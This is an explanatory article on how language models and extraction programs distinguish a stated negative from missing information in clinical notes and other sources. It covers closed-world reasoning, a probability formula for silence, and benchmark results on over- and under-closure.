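The last two programs have the same accuracy but make opposite errors. One error is under-closure, labeling a denial "not documented", which leaves open a question that the note answers. The other is over-closure, answering "no" when the note doesn't address the question. Half of the third program's "no" answers have no support in the notes, yet its accuracy is 97%, and merging "no" with "not documented" gives it a perfect score.

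A useful test therefore reports precision and recall for "no" separately. Low precision can point to over-closure, and low recall to under-closure. A full table comparing the correct answers with the program's answers is better still, because a program can also miss a denial by labeling it "yes".

*Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients* (Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues, 2024) includes tables of this kind for ChatGPT-4, now an old model. ChatGPT-4 sorted 54,569 records of bicycle and scooter injuries into "wearing helmet", "not wearing helmet" and "unknown". The "unknown" category also included records that didn't mention a helmet. The researchers compared the model's answers with a keyword search that found 5,980 patients without helmets.

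With a short prompt, ChatGPT-4 labeled 4,072 of those patients as wearing a helmet. With a more detailed prompt, it labeled 2,124 of them "unknown". Its labels almost exactly matched the search results only when the prompt contained all the search terms. With that prompt, the model had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 1.00 for "not wearing helmet" on 400 records that the researchers coded by hand.

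Even kappa can be high while a model gets denials wrong. Burford and colleagues ran the longest prompt on five different days. On three of them, the model wrongly moved about 2,900 patients from "not wearing helmet" to "wearing helmet". Kappa across the five runs was still 0.91, largely because the model labeled 43,478 records "unknown" in every run.

### What models put in empty fields

Kaczmarek and colleagues also split the model's results by whether the clinicians had found an answer in the note. The percentages are shares of all items.

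| Clinicians' answer | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 90.42% | 5.96% |
| A specific value | 1.57% | 2.05% |

On an average form, the clinicians filled in about five items. The model got about two of these right and filled in about eight more that the clinicians had left as "unknown". At best, about one in five of the values it supplied was correct.

In the researchers' own table, the model answered "unknown" for at most 92.5% of items, compared with 96.4% for the clinicians. It therefore filled in too many items, although the researchers describe it as cautious and biased towards "unknown". The table doesn't show how many of the unsupported answers were "no" and how many were other answers, such as "yes" or "normal". The model also has 8 billion parameters, so its results are a weak guide to how the best current models would perform. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale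 Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) describes a much larger set of hand-labeled notes for such tests, with 5,746 notes and a similar form that allows "unknown" for every item.

Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, also scored blanks separately. They used a model of the same size to extract 61 items per patient from German notes on prostate cancer. Most items were dates, scores and measurements, so the test covered missing values rather than denials. Where the hospital's research database had "unknown", the model gave no value about 80% of the time and supplied one in the other 20%.

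Some of those extra values may have been correct, because people overlook things when they fill in forms. Nachbar and colleagues checked 24 cases in which the model gave a date for a score of the patient's general fitness but the database had none. The note contained the score in 23 cases, and the model had the right date for 14. A simple comparison with the database would have counted all 24 as errors. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, filled in more of the fields that people had left empty and matched the database slightly less well overall.

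Omissions in human labels also complicate tests of newer models. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, GPT-5.2 read 100 neurology notes and reported 83 features that the human labels did not include. A second review judged 45 of these probably valid. The rest included misread negations and guesses from indirect evidence, such as a drug on the patient's medication list. The labels recorded only whether a feature was present, so the study does not score "no" separately.

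*Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* describes a clearer case of a model filling in missing information. Two emergency reports did not state how the patient's pain had begun. The reference answer was "not reported", but the model chose labels such as "acute" and "gradual". The researchers picked these reports to illustrate types of error, so the examples don't indicate how common the mistake is.

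### Tests that cannot detect the confusion

Many recent tests merge "no" and "not documented" before scoring. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 models on 380 notes and 29 conditions. The only possible answers were "yes" and "no", so a model that found a denial and one that found no mention of the condition would both answer "no". The best models had F1 scores of around 72% for finding the conditions that patients did have, but the test cannot show whether any of the models could tell a denial from a missing mention.

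de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, built the merger into the human labels. Their reviewers marked a condition as absent if a patient's notes did not mention it. The researchers acknowledge that missing evidence is not evidence of absence, but a model that made this inference every time would still match their labels.

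The labels used by de Jesus and colleagues can also penalize a model for reporting a denial correctly. One note stated that the patient denied having diabetes but also listed a diabetes drug and a blood test result that fits the disease. They counted "diabetes" as the right answer, and the patient probably did have it. Two of the five models answered that the patient didn't have diabetes. Those models may have followed the stated negative, which would have been correct on a form about what the patient told the doctor.

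Other studies collect the three labels but merge two of them in scoring. In *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms*, Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2025) let models answer "yes", "no" or "not available" about each diagnosis but counted both "no" and "not available" as negative, so a model lost no points for answering "no" about a diagnosis that the note never mentioned. For questions about a patient's history, the study grouped "yes" with "no" instead, so an unsupported "no" did count as an error.

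*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a program that compares a report with an image classifier's scores for the X-ray. The labeling step separates findings the radiologist denied from findings the report doesn't mention, but both get the error label "omission" if the image score is high. If an effusion is visible, whoever corrects the report would want to know whether the radiologist falsely wrote "no effusion" or didn't mention it.

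*GreenRFM* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models separate "no" from "not documented". An expert checked 565 labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports, and the paper compares the expert's labels with the model's in a three-way table. But the third label covers both "uncertain" and "missing", so a report of a "possible hernia" and a report that never mentions one would get the same label. None of these studies provides a table comparing a 2026 model's "yes", "no" and "not documented" answers with human labels, so the error rate for the best current models remains unknown.

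A language model that grades other models can make the same mistake. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a project that tests what models know by having them write encyclopedia articles. Another model then checks each claim against outside evidence and labels it "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The developers found that a checking model tends to treat a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't mention it, unless an explicit rule covers that case. If an article gives a scientist's birthplace but the evidence covers only her research, such a checker would count the birthplace as false, and the writing model would appear to make more errors than the evidence shows.

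## When silence justifies a "no", and whether models can tell

Sometimes a missing entry is enough for a "no". An airline enters every flight it runs in its database, so if the database has no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveler can conclude that the airline doesn't fly that route. But if an article about a scientist's research leaves out her birthplace, a reader can't rule out any birthplace, because nobody expects the article to cover her whole life.

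### Closed and open worlds

The airline example comes from Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), which set out two ways of reading a database. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats any statement it can't derive from the database as false, while under the open-world assumption it treats the statement as unknown.

Reiter illustrated the difference with a small school. Teacher a teaches students A and B, teacher b teaches B, teacher c teaches C, and teacher d has no entry. Under the closed-world assumption, a program asked who doesn't teach B answers c and d. Under the open-world assumption it can't name anyone, because the database doesn't include the fact that c or d doesn't teach B. To get the sensible answer, somebody would have to enter the negative facts too, and this school has eight of them and four positive ones. In larger databases the negatives outnumber the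 positives by far more, so it is practical to store only the positives.

Reiter stated plainly that the convention presumes total knowledge of the subject. If the school's clerk doesn't know whether a teaches C and leaves the entry out, the database returns "no" even though the answer is unknown.

The closed-world assumption can also contradict the database. Suppose a record states that a patient has either pneumonia or bronchitis. A program can't prove either disease from that statement alone, so it treats both as absent, which the record rules out. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent database whose statements each contain at most one positive claim (a Horn database). A plain list of facts meets that condition, but a medical note saying that a patient has one of two diseases doesn't.

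Large public knowledge bases have the opposite problem, since nobody could enter everything true about the world. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a short entry on Marie Curie that lists her as a citizen of Poland. Asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world program answers "no" and an open-world program answers "unknown". Both assumptions are too extreme for general use. An open-world program that stores only positive facts can never answer "no", while a closed-world program would answer that Curie did not win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, because the sample entry leaves it out.

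Practical systems therefore treat some parts of the data as complete and others as possibly incomplete. One shortcut assumes that if a field has any value, it has all of them. An entry that lists one award would imply that the person won no others, while an empty field for pets would imply nothing. This works well for birthplaces, since everyone has exactly one. It fails for Curie's citizenship, because the entry lists Poland and omits France and Russia.

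A safer method is to declare a particular list complete. If the list of people Curie advised is declared complete and Louis de Broglie is not on it, a program can conclude that she did not advise him. A known total can show that a list is incomplete. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a knowledge base that lists 2 of Curie's 37 awards, or 5.4%. An award's absence from that list is almost no evidence that she did not win it.

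### The coverage rule

Text seldom formally declares that it is complete, so a reader has to work out what each source covers. According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), when a source doesn't mention something, "no" is justified only if the source is complete and its scope contains the question's scope. The paper writes the second condition as S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is what the question asks about and S(E) is what the evidence covers.

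Suppose someone asks whether the man in the example note has coughed up blood since he fell ill. None of these invented sources mentions blood.

| Source | Complete? | Covers the whole illness? | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The emergency note | no | unclear | unknown |
| Questionnaire: "All symptoms since the illness began: cough, fever" | yes | yes | no |
| Nurse's sheet: "All symptoms seen in the department: cough, fever" | yes | no | unknown |

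The nurse's sheet can be accurate and complete even if the man coughed up blood on the way to the hospital. A model that looks only for words like "all" or "complete" would wrongly treat the sheet's silence as a "no".

The "no" from the questionnaire is an inference rather than a stated negative, since the word "blood" appears nowhere on the form. A program should label the finding "not mentioned" and store the inferred "no" separately, along with the source that justifies it. If somebody later discovers that a page of the questionnaire was missing, they can then withdraw the inference without relabeling the text.

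A claim of completeness can also be false. A doctor who writes that all other systems were negative in effect declares a closed world for the review of symptoms. Berdahl and colleagues recorded doctors who often wrote this without discussing all the systems. The rule determines what follows if a source covers everything it claims to cover, but the reader still has to decide whether it does.

### When a source is only partly complete

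Most medical records are not complete, but they aren't random either. Doctors leave out some findings much more often than others, so silence can shift the probability of a finding without settling it. Three numbers determine how far:

- p is the probability that the patient has the finding, before the reader considers the silence.
- r is the chance that the doctor records the finding if it is present.
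- s is the chance that the doctor records its absence if it is absent.

A patient with the finding has a silent record with probability 1 − r, and a patient without it has one with probability 1 − s. Bayes' rule then gives

P(present given silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − s)].

The numerator counts the silent records of patients who have the finding, and the denominator all silent records. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the finding, so p = 0.10.

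| r | s | Silent records, finding present | Silent records, finding absent | Probability given silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 630 | 10 / 640 = 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 80 | 810 | 80 / 890 = 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 70 | 90 | 70 / 160 = 44% |

With r = 0.9, doctors nearly always write the finding down when they see it, so silence cuts the probability that the patient has it from 10% to under 2%. With r = 0.2, they rarely mention the finding whether it is present or absent, so silence barely changes the probability. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.9, silence makes the finding more than four times as likely.

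That last combination is unusual but possible. A clinic might ask every patient about violence at home, with staff writing "no" in the ordinary record but keeping most "yes" answers in a confidential file. Someone who sees only the ordinary record should then worry more about a patient whose entry is blank than about the average patient.

The formula also has an odds form, which shows when silence lowers the probability:

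odds after silence = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / (1 − s)].

The last fraction is below 1 only when r is greater than s. If r equals s, silence leaves the odds unchanged, and if r is smaller, silence raises them. The formula assumes that doctors never record a present finding as absent or the reverse. Zakim and colleagues' tablet interviews suggest that they sometimes do. In that case, r and s should each be the chance of any mention, right or wrong.

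Silence in a medical record is normally some evidence of absence, because doctors usually record present findings more often than absent ones. As a claim about probability, the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is exactly right only when r equals s. It is better as a warning against treating weak evidence as proof.

A chart's silence about a symptom can be very weak evidence that the patient doesn't have it. Among head and neck cancer survivors, charts and survey answers correlated at only r = 0.04 to 0.36 for most symptoms. Suppose that one patient in ten has such a symptom and that doctors never write down its absence, which is the assumption most favorable to reading silence as "no". Silence would then lower the probability of the symptom from 10% to only between 9.6% and 6.6%. For pain, with r = 0.75, silence would lower it to 2.7%.

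The coverage rule is the extreme case of the formula. A complete source has r = 1 for everything in its scope, so the probability given silence is zero, whatever p is. When r is less than 1, the reader needs estimates of r and s for the particular finding and kind of record, and few people have them. A low probability may be good enough for some purposes, such as filling in a clinical score with a missing item, but a finding that isn't mentioned is still not a stated negative.

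### Charting by exception

Some hospitals deliberately make a closed-world assumption in their nursing records. The insurer NSO's *Charting by exception* describes a system in which nurses generally record only abnormal or unexpected findings, so a blank is supposed to mean that the patient was normal.

In the formula, such a chart has a high r and an s close to zero. With p = 0.10, r = 0.9 and s = 0, a blank leaves a 1.1% chance that the patient has the problem. But r depends on nurses checking. If they skip half of the checks, r falls to 0.45 and the chance rises to 5.8%, although the chart looks the same.

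The College of Registered Nurses of Manitoba's *Practice Expectation Spotlight* (2020) lists conditions that help keep r high. It accepts charting by exception only alongside up-to-date patient assessments, evidence-based clinical protocols and clear criteria set in advance. It warns that without them the practice can look much like hardly documenting at all.

In *Lama Romero v. Asociacion* (1994), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a jury's verdict against a hospital whose nurses charted by exception. The patient had developed an infection after surgery, and the chart had no full account of its early signs. The trial judge had reasoned that the jury could treat the hospital's record-keeping as evidence of careless monitoring. NSO also warns nurses that a patient's lawyer may argue that anything not charted was not done.

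The nurse and the lawyer read the same blank in opposite ways, and nobody can tell from the chart which reading is right. A signature for each completed check would help because it shows that somebody looked. A language model needs both that signature and the hospital's charting rules before it can read a blank as "normal".

### CROWN-QA: same facts, different coverage

Min and colleagues built a benchmark called CROWN-QA to test whether language models follow the coverage rule. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of examples about student records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogs. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which don't mention what the question asks about, and they differ only in how they describe the source.

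In one pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025, an invented conference, published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans". Both versions list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" in the version where the list comes from the conference's "master index", and "unknown" in the version where it comes from a "highlights digest".

Half of the pairs, including this one, contrast a complete source with a partial one. The other half contrast a complete source with one that is complete for the wrong scope, such as an index of the main track when the question is about all tracks.

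The researchers measured over-closure as a share of the "unknown" cases and under-closure as a share of the "no" cases. They also counted the pairs in which a model got both answers right. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the examples right but none of the pairs, and one that flips a coin gets a quarter of the pairs.

The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. With a default prompt that didn't explain the rule, the over-closure rate was 37% for Qwen, 41% for Haiku and 76% for Gemma. Haiku got both answers right in 48% of the pairs, Qwen in 43% and Gemma in 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from coin flips.

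These default rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The prompt asked whether the absence "licenses a negative answer" and offered the labels "CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE" and "UNKNOWN" without defining them. Few users would word a question that way, and a model could take "CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE" to mean only that the phrase wasn't on the list. When the prompt explained the rule, over-closure fell to 27% for Qwen, 13% for Haiku and 45% for Gemma.

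### Where the models failed

The examples describe coverage in four ways. Some state it outright, some paraphrase it, and some only imply it through the type of source, such as "master index" or "highlights digest". The rest are traps that mention a complete source without establishing that the evidence shown covers the question. The table shows the share of complete-versus-partial pairs in which both answers were right when the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

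| Description of coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 94.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Paraphrased | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Implied | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
| Trap | 33.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |

Even these small models can apply the rule when the source's coverage is given in the text, but they mostly fail when they have to infer it.

When sources only implied how much they covered, the models treated a briefing summary or an activity feed much like a definitive index. Across the four main prompts, they answered 82% to 100% of the implicitly complete cases correctly but recognized only 0% to 28% of the implicitly partial ones. The pattern held for all four kinds of partial source, so one odd phrase did not cause it.

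The right answers come from the settings that generated the examples, with a manual check of a sample. Min and colleagues report no human scores. A reader would surely notice that a highlights digest leaves things out, but might hesitate over an "update bulletin". Some of the errors may therefore be on cases that people would also find doubtful.

The models did better when the source was complete but covered the wrong scope than when it was partial. With the default prompt, Haiku got 69% of the wrong-scope pairs right and 26% of the partial-source pairs. The label "main-track index" states what the index covers, whereas readers have to know already that a digest is incomplete.

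### Why prompting moved the errors around

Min and colleagues tried several prompts. Each cell gives over-closure, then under-closure.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule explained | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" when unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
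| Rule, with a second look | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Structured description of coverage | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

Explaining the rule and asking for reasoning brought real gains, raising the share of pairs with both answers right to 68% for Qwen, 80% for Haiku and 71% for Gemma. Much of the other change traded one kind of error for the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when unsure halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Asking for a second look pushed Qwen further towards "unknown" and Gemma further towards "no".

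Telling a model to be careful makes it more likely to answer "unknown", but it doesn't teach the model what a highlights digest covers. A second look raised the share of implicitly partial sources that Qwen recognized to 58%, the highest in the study. But Qwen also answered "unknown" for 46% of the implicitly complete sources, and it got both answers right in only 14% of those pairs.

The last prompt in the table had each model write down the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence, and whether the evidence covered the question's full scope. When the final judgment was wrong, the researchers looked for the earliest mistake, which was in the description of the evidence in 50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. The models usually understood the question but misdescribed the source. However, their written answers to these steps don't necessarily reflect how they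 reached their judgments.

### The same test on real documents

A smaller part of CROWN-QA has 533 sets, each with one question and three extracts from conference proceedings or US drug labels. One extract covers everything the question asks about, one is complete for a narrower scope, and one includes only some of the material. For the proceedings, these are the full title lists of two collections, the full list of one collection, and some of the titles from both.

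The table gives the share of correct answers for the proceedings.

| Model and prompt | Both lists: "no" | One list: "unknown" | Selection: "unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, default | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, rule explained | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Haiku, default | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Haiku, rule explained | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
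| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma, default | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, rule explained | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

The same explanation of the rule led Qwen to answer "unknown" every time and Gemma to answer "no" almost every time. It also made Haiku worse on both kinds of incomplete list. Testing the wording on one model would not have shown how it affects another.

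Asking for reasoning nearly solved the narrower-list cases, but Haiku and Gemma still treated most selections as complete lists. For every model and prompt, selections were at least as hard as narrower lists.

The models found drug labels easier. One question was whether the warnings section of an atropine label contained the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The selection in that set was the label's Highlights page, which includes a statement that it doesn't contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku recognized 85% of such selections as incomplete, Qwen 97% and Gemma all of them. This fits the results on the invented examples, where the models also did well once the text included a statement of its limits.

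### A later test with the rule written out

Min and colleagues did not test a frontier model (one of the most capable available), and neither did a later study of a similar question, *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026). The later study tested six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its prompts specify exactly how to treat missing facts, so the models don't have to infer what a source covers.

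In one scenario, a piece of software called Service F may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. It has passed its tests, but the facts include nothing about approval. When asked whether it may go live, the correct answer is "unknown" in the open-world version and "no" in the closed-world version. In a third version, the prompt specifies which kinds of fact are listed completely, and the answer is "no" only if approvals are among them.

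The benchmark has 320 scenarios in all three versions. In 192 of them, the right answer depends on how the prompt treats missing facts. In the rest, the answer is the same every time, so a model can ignore the instruction and still get them right. A program that always treats missing facts the same way gets 70% of all the answers right, but it never gets all three versions of a scenario right when the answer should change.

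| Model | All answers | All three versions right, where the answer changes | "No" when the fact's kind is complete | "Unknown" when it is not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
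| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

The last two columns cover only the third version, where the main error was under-closure, the opposite of what CROWN-QA found by default. Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium correctly left every open question open, but they answered "unknown" in 38% to 50% of the cases where the prompt had declared the information complete. All three made the same mistake when they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. They asked in 21% to 23% of the cases where the fact's absence was enough to deny the request.

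When DeepSeek V4 Flash compared a complete source with a partial one, it mostly made the other error. It treated silence in the partial source as a "no" 30% of the time. Which error is more common therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and neither benchmark shows that language models in general favor one error.

Llama 4 Maverick, a model from 2025, got nearly everything right, so the questions are evidently clear enough to answer, and following a stated rule doesn't require the newest model. But all the scenarios come from templates, with short facts and formal definitions. Neither benchmark gives the error rate of the best current models, and only CROWN-QA tests the harder skill of working out coverage from ordinary language.

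### Noticing that something is missing

Before applying the coverage rule, a reader has to make sure the text doesn't mention the finding. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking for the missing parts. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code.

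The best of the 14 models at finding omissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached an average F1 of 71%. Three of the models also did the reverse task of finding lines that the researchers had inserted, and scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average for omissions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for attention to match. In support of this, they found that marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

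AbsenceBench tests whether a model can find gaps when it has the original document, which is a complete list of what should be there. CROWN-QA tests whether a model can decide what a gap means when the examples make the gap obvious. A model could do well on either and badly on the other.

A reader of a medical note has no original to compare it with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) comes closer to that setting by having models check clinical notes against the conversations they summarize. *One note in three* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at spotting notes with added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 at spotting notes with something missing, where 0.5 is chance. Listing the important facts and then checking the note for each one caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones.

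This gap is smaller in more capable models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers that contained wrong items or lacked right ones. Small models caught wrong items six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a frontier model the ratio was only about 1.4 to 1.5, which the researchers attribute to a greater willingness to add items rather than a better ability to find missing ones.

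### "Refuted" and "not enough information"

Fact-checkers need the same distinction. They usually label a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", depending on the evidence. The words "denies chest pain" refute the claim that the man had chest pain and support the claim that he had none. If the evidence doesn't mention chest pain, the right label for either claim is "not enough information".

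A negation in the claim can lead a model to the wrong verdict even when it has read the evidence correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes five cases in which a model reasoned that a claim was refuted but then marked it as supported. Two of the five claims contained a negation.

Merging "refuted" with "not enough information" changes what a test appears to show. When *LLMpedia* checked articles by GPT-5 mini against Wikipedia, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Merging the last two groups would have made nearly a third of the claims look false. A person reviewed 99 of the automatic verdicts, 33 with each label, and marked only 24 claims as refuted. The automatic checker seems to have labeled claims as refuted too often.

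Models can also read silence as a "yes". In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of New York court decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The best models reached 97% accuracy, but models still marked some unsupported claims as supported, and they found missing support harder to detect than a direct contradiction. The most misleading claims mentioned plausible precedents that the decision never cited. These are hard to catch because they fit the subject and the decision contains no words that contradict them.

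Other models answer "not enough evidence" too often. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three open models on scientific claims, about half of which lacked enough evidence for a verdict. Qwen3 gave that answer for 64% of the claims and Llama 3.1 for 60%. The researchers then paired each language model with a smaller program that compares a claim with a passage, and used "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 right ones. As in CROWN-QA, a blanket rule favoring caution mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

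For some claims, the correct label depends on where a test's designers set the boundary between a stated negative and missing information. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* includes a claim that evidence traced to a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label was "refuted", but the model answered that the passages contained nothing about the event. The claim's origin is a strong reason to disbelieve it, but no passage included a denial that the event took place. A test can reasonably use either label if its instructions specify which one to choose.

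## Deciding when inputs are missing

A missing fact matters to a decision only if it could change the result. If the man in the example note has seven "no" answers on the PERC checklist and no entry for hemoptysis, the missing answer determines whether he needs a test for a lung clot. If his pulse were 110 instead of 96, he would fail the checklist, which requires a pulse below 100, whether or not he had hemoptysis.

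### The range test

Many medical decisions depend on a score that adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. When some inputs are missing, a program can still work out the lowest possible total, S_min, by giving each missing input its fewest points. Giving each one its most points produces the highest possible total, S_max. With a threshold T, there are three possible results:

- If S_min ≥ T, the patient reaches the threshold whatever the missing facts are.
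- If S_max < T, the patient can't reach it.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the decision is not determinable yet.

The CHADS2 score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. The table applies the test to a 65-year-old man.

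| Facts in the note | Lowest total | Highest total | High risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier stroke, other conditions not mentioned | 2 | 5 | yes |
| No stroke, heart failure or diabetes, blood pressure not mentioned | 0 | 1 | no |
| None of the four conditions mentioned | 0 | 5 | not determinable |

The note with the earlier stroke is missing three of the five inputs, but the decision can still be determined from it. The number of missing inputs is therefore a poor way to judge whether a note contains enough information.

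The test ignores how likely each value is, unlike the calculation of a finding's probability when it isn't mentioned. A 1% chance of an earlier stroke leaves the decision undetermined just as a 50% chance does. The test can easily handle stated uncertainty by counting "possible earlier stroke" as anything from 0 to 2 points.

### A HEART score without a troponin result

The HEART score estimates the short-term risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, the ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 is moderate and 7 or more is high. Suppose the laboratory hasn't finished the troponin test.

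| Points from the other four inputs | Possible total | Risk group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0–2 | low |
| 1 | 1–3 | low |
| 2 | 2–4 | low or moderate |
| 3 | 3–5 | low or moderate |
| 4 | 4–6 | moderate |
| 5 | 5–7 | moderate or high |
| 6 | 6–8 | moderate or high |
| 7 | 7–9 | high |
| 8 | 8–10 | high |

The troponin result can change the HEART risk group in four of the nine rows, while the group in the other five can be determined without it. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will want the result even when it can't change the group.

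With two missing inputs, the order of the questions matters. Suppose the ECG, age and risk factors add up to 0 points, and both the history and the troponin are missing. The total could be anything from 0 to 4, so the patient could be at low or moderate risk. If the troponin is worth 0 or 1 point, the total can't exceed 3 and nobody needs to ask about the history. If it is worth 2 points, the history could still move the patient from low to moderate risk. A program that recalculates the range after each answer can often stop early.

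### How language models handle missing inputs

The arithmetic is easy, but language models often don't do it. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 16 medical scores, using 94 short cases written by a physician. Some cases contained every input, some had gaps that couldn't change the decision, and some had gaps that could. The model had to answer that the patient met the criterion, that the patient didn't, or that it couldn't tell. The researchers first asked each model to explain each score and counted only its answers on the scores it explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules can't account for the results.

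In results from February 2026, eight models given a basic prompt got 93% to 100% of the cases with complete information right. They got 11% to 64% of the undeterminable cases right, because they often gave a definite answer. In July, Watanabe and colleagues published a version with 188 cases, in which the same models got 9% to 64% of the undeterminable cases right.

Two examples from the paper show errors in opposite directions. In the first, a patient had acute pancreatitis (a sudden inflammation of the pancreas), and the question was whether it was severe. The score has eight criteria, and the pancreatitis counts as severe if the patient meets at least three. Four were normal and the case didn't mention the other four, so the total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro correctly noted that the patient would need abnormal results on at least three of the four missing tests. It then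 answered that the pancreatitis was not severe, because the known results were reassuring. This treated an unlikely result as if it had been ruled out.

The other case was a newborn who already had 7 points on the Apgar score, which counts 7 or more as normal. The muscle tone score was missing and could add 0 to 2 points. GPT-5.2 answered that it couldn't determine the result, although every possible total was in the normal range.

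Filling in a plausible value was by far the more common mistake. It accounted for 102 (82%) of the 125 wrong answers to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and for 76% in the July version. Another 14% of the February errors came from treating any gap as a reason to withhold judgment or to choose the more severe result as a precaution.

Scores with many components were harder. With step-by-step reasoning, the models got 59% of the undeterminable cases right for scores with up to five components, but only 32% for longer ones. The researchers also had each model check its own answers, but keeping only those it judged correct did not improve its accuracy on undeterminable cases.

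### Warnings and worked examples

The researchers also tried a safety prompt, which added to the step-by-step prompt a warning that the user would go to prison over mistakes and an instruction to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. In the February version, the safety prompt raised accuracy on undeterminable cases for six of the eight models, but it also lowered accuracy on determinable cases for four of them. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy, for example, rose from 73% to 86% on undeterminable cases but fell from 81% to 62% on determinable ones.

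A different prompt worked much better. It explained how to calculate the lowest and highest totals and gave three worked examples from a stroke score that was not in the test. The table shows the July results, with accuracy on determinable cases followed by accuracy on undeterminable ones.

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Range test explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 9% | 83% / 30% | 94% / 96% |
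| o3-pro | 97% / 39% | 97% / 41% | 93% / 98% |
| GPT-4o | 71% / 58% | 77% / 58% | 93% / 90% |
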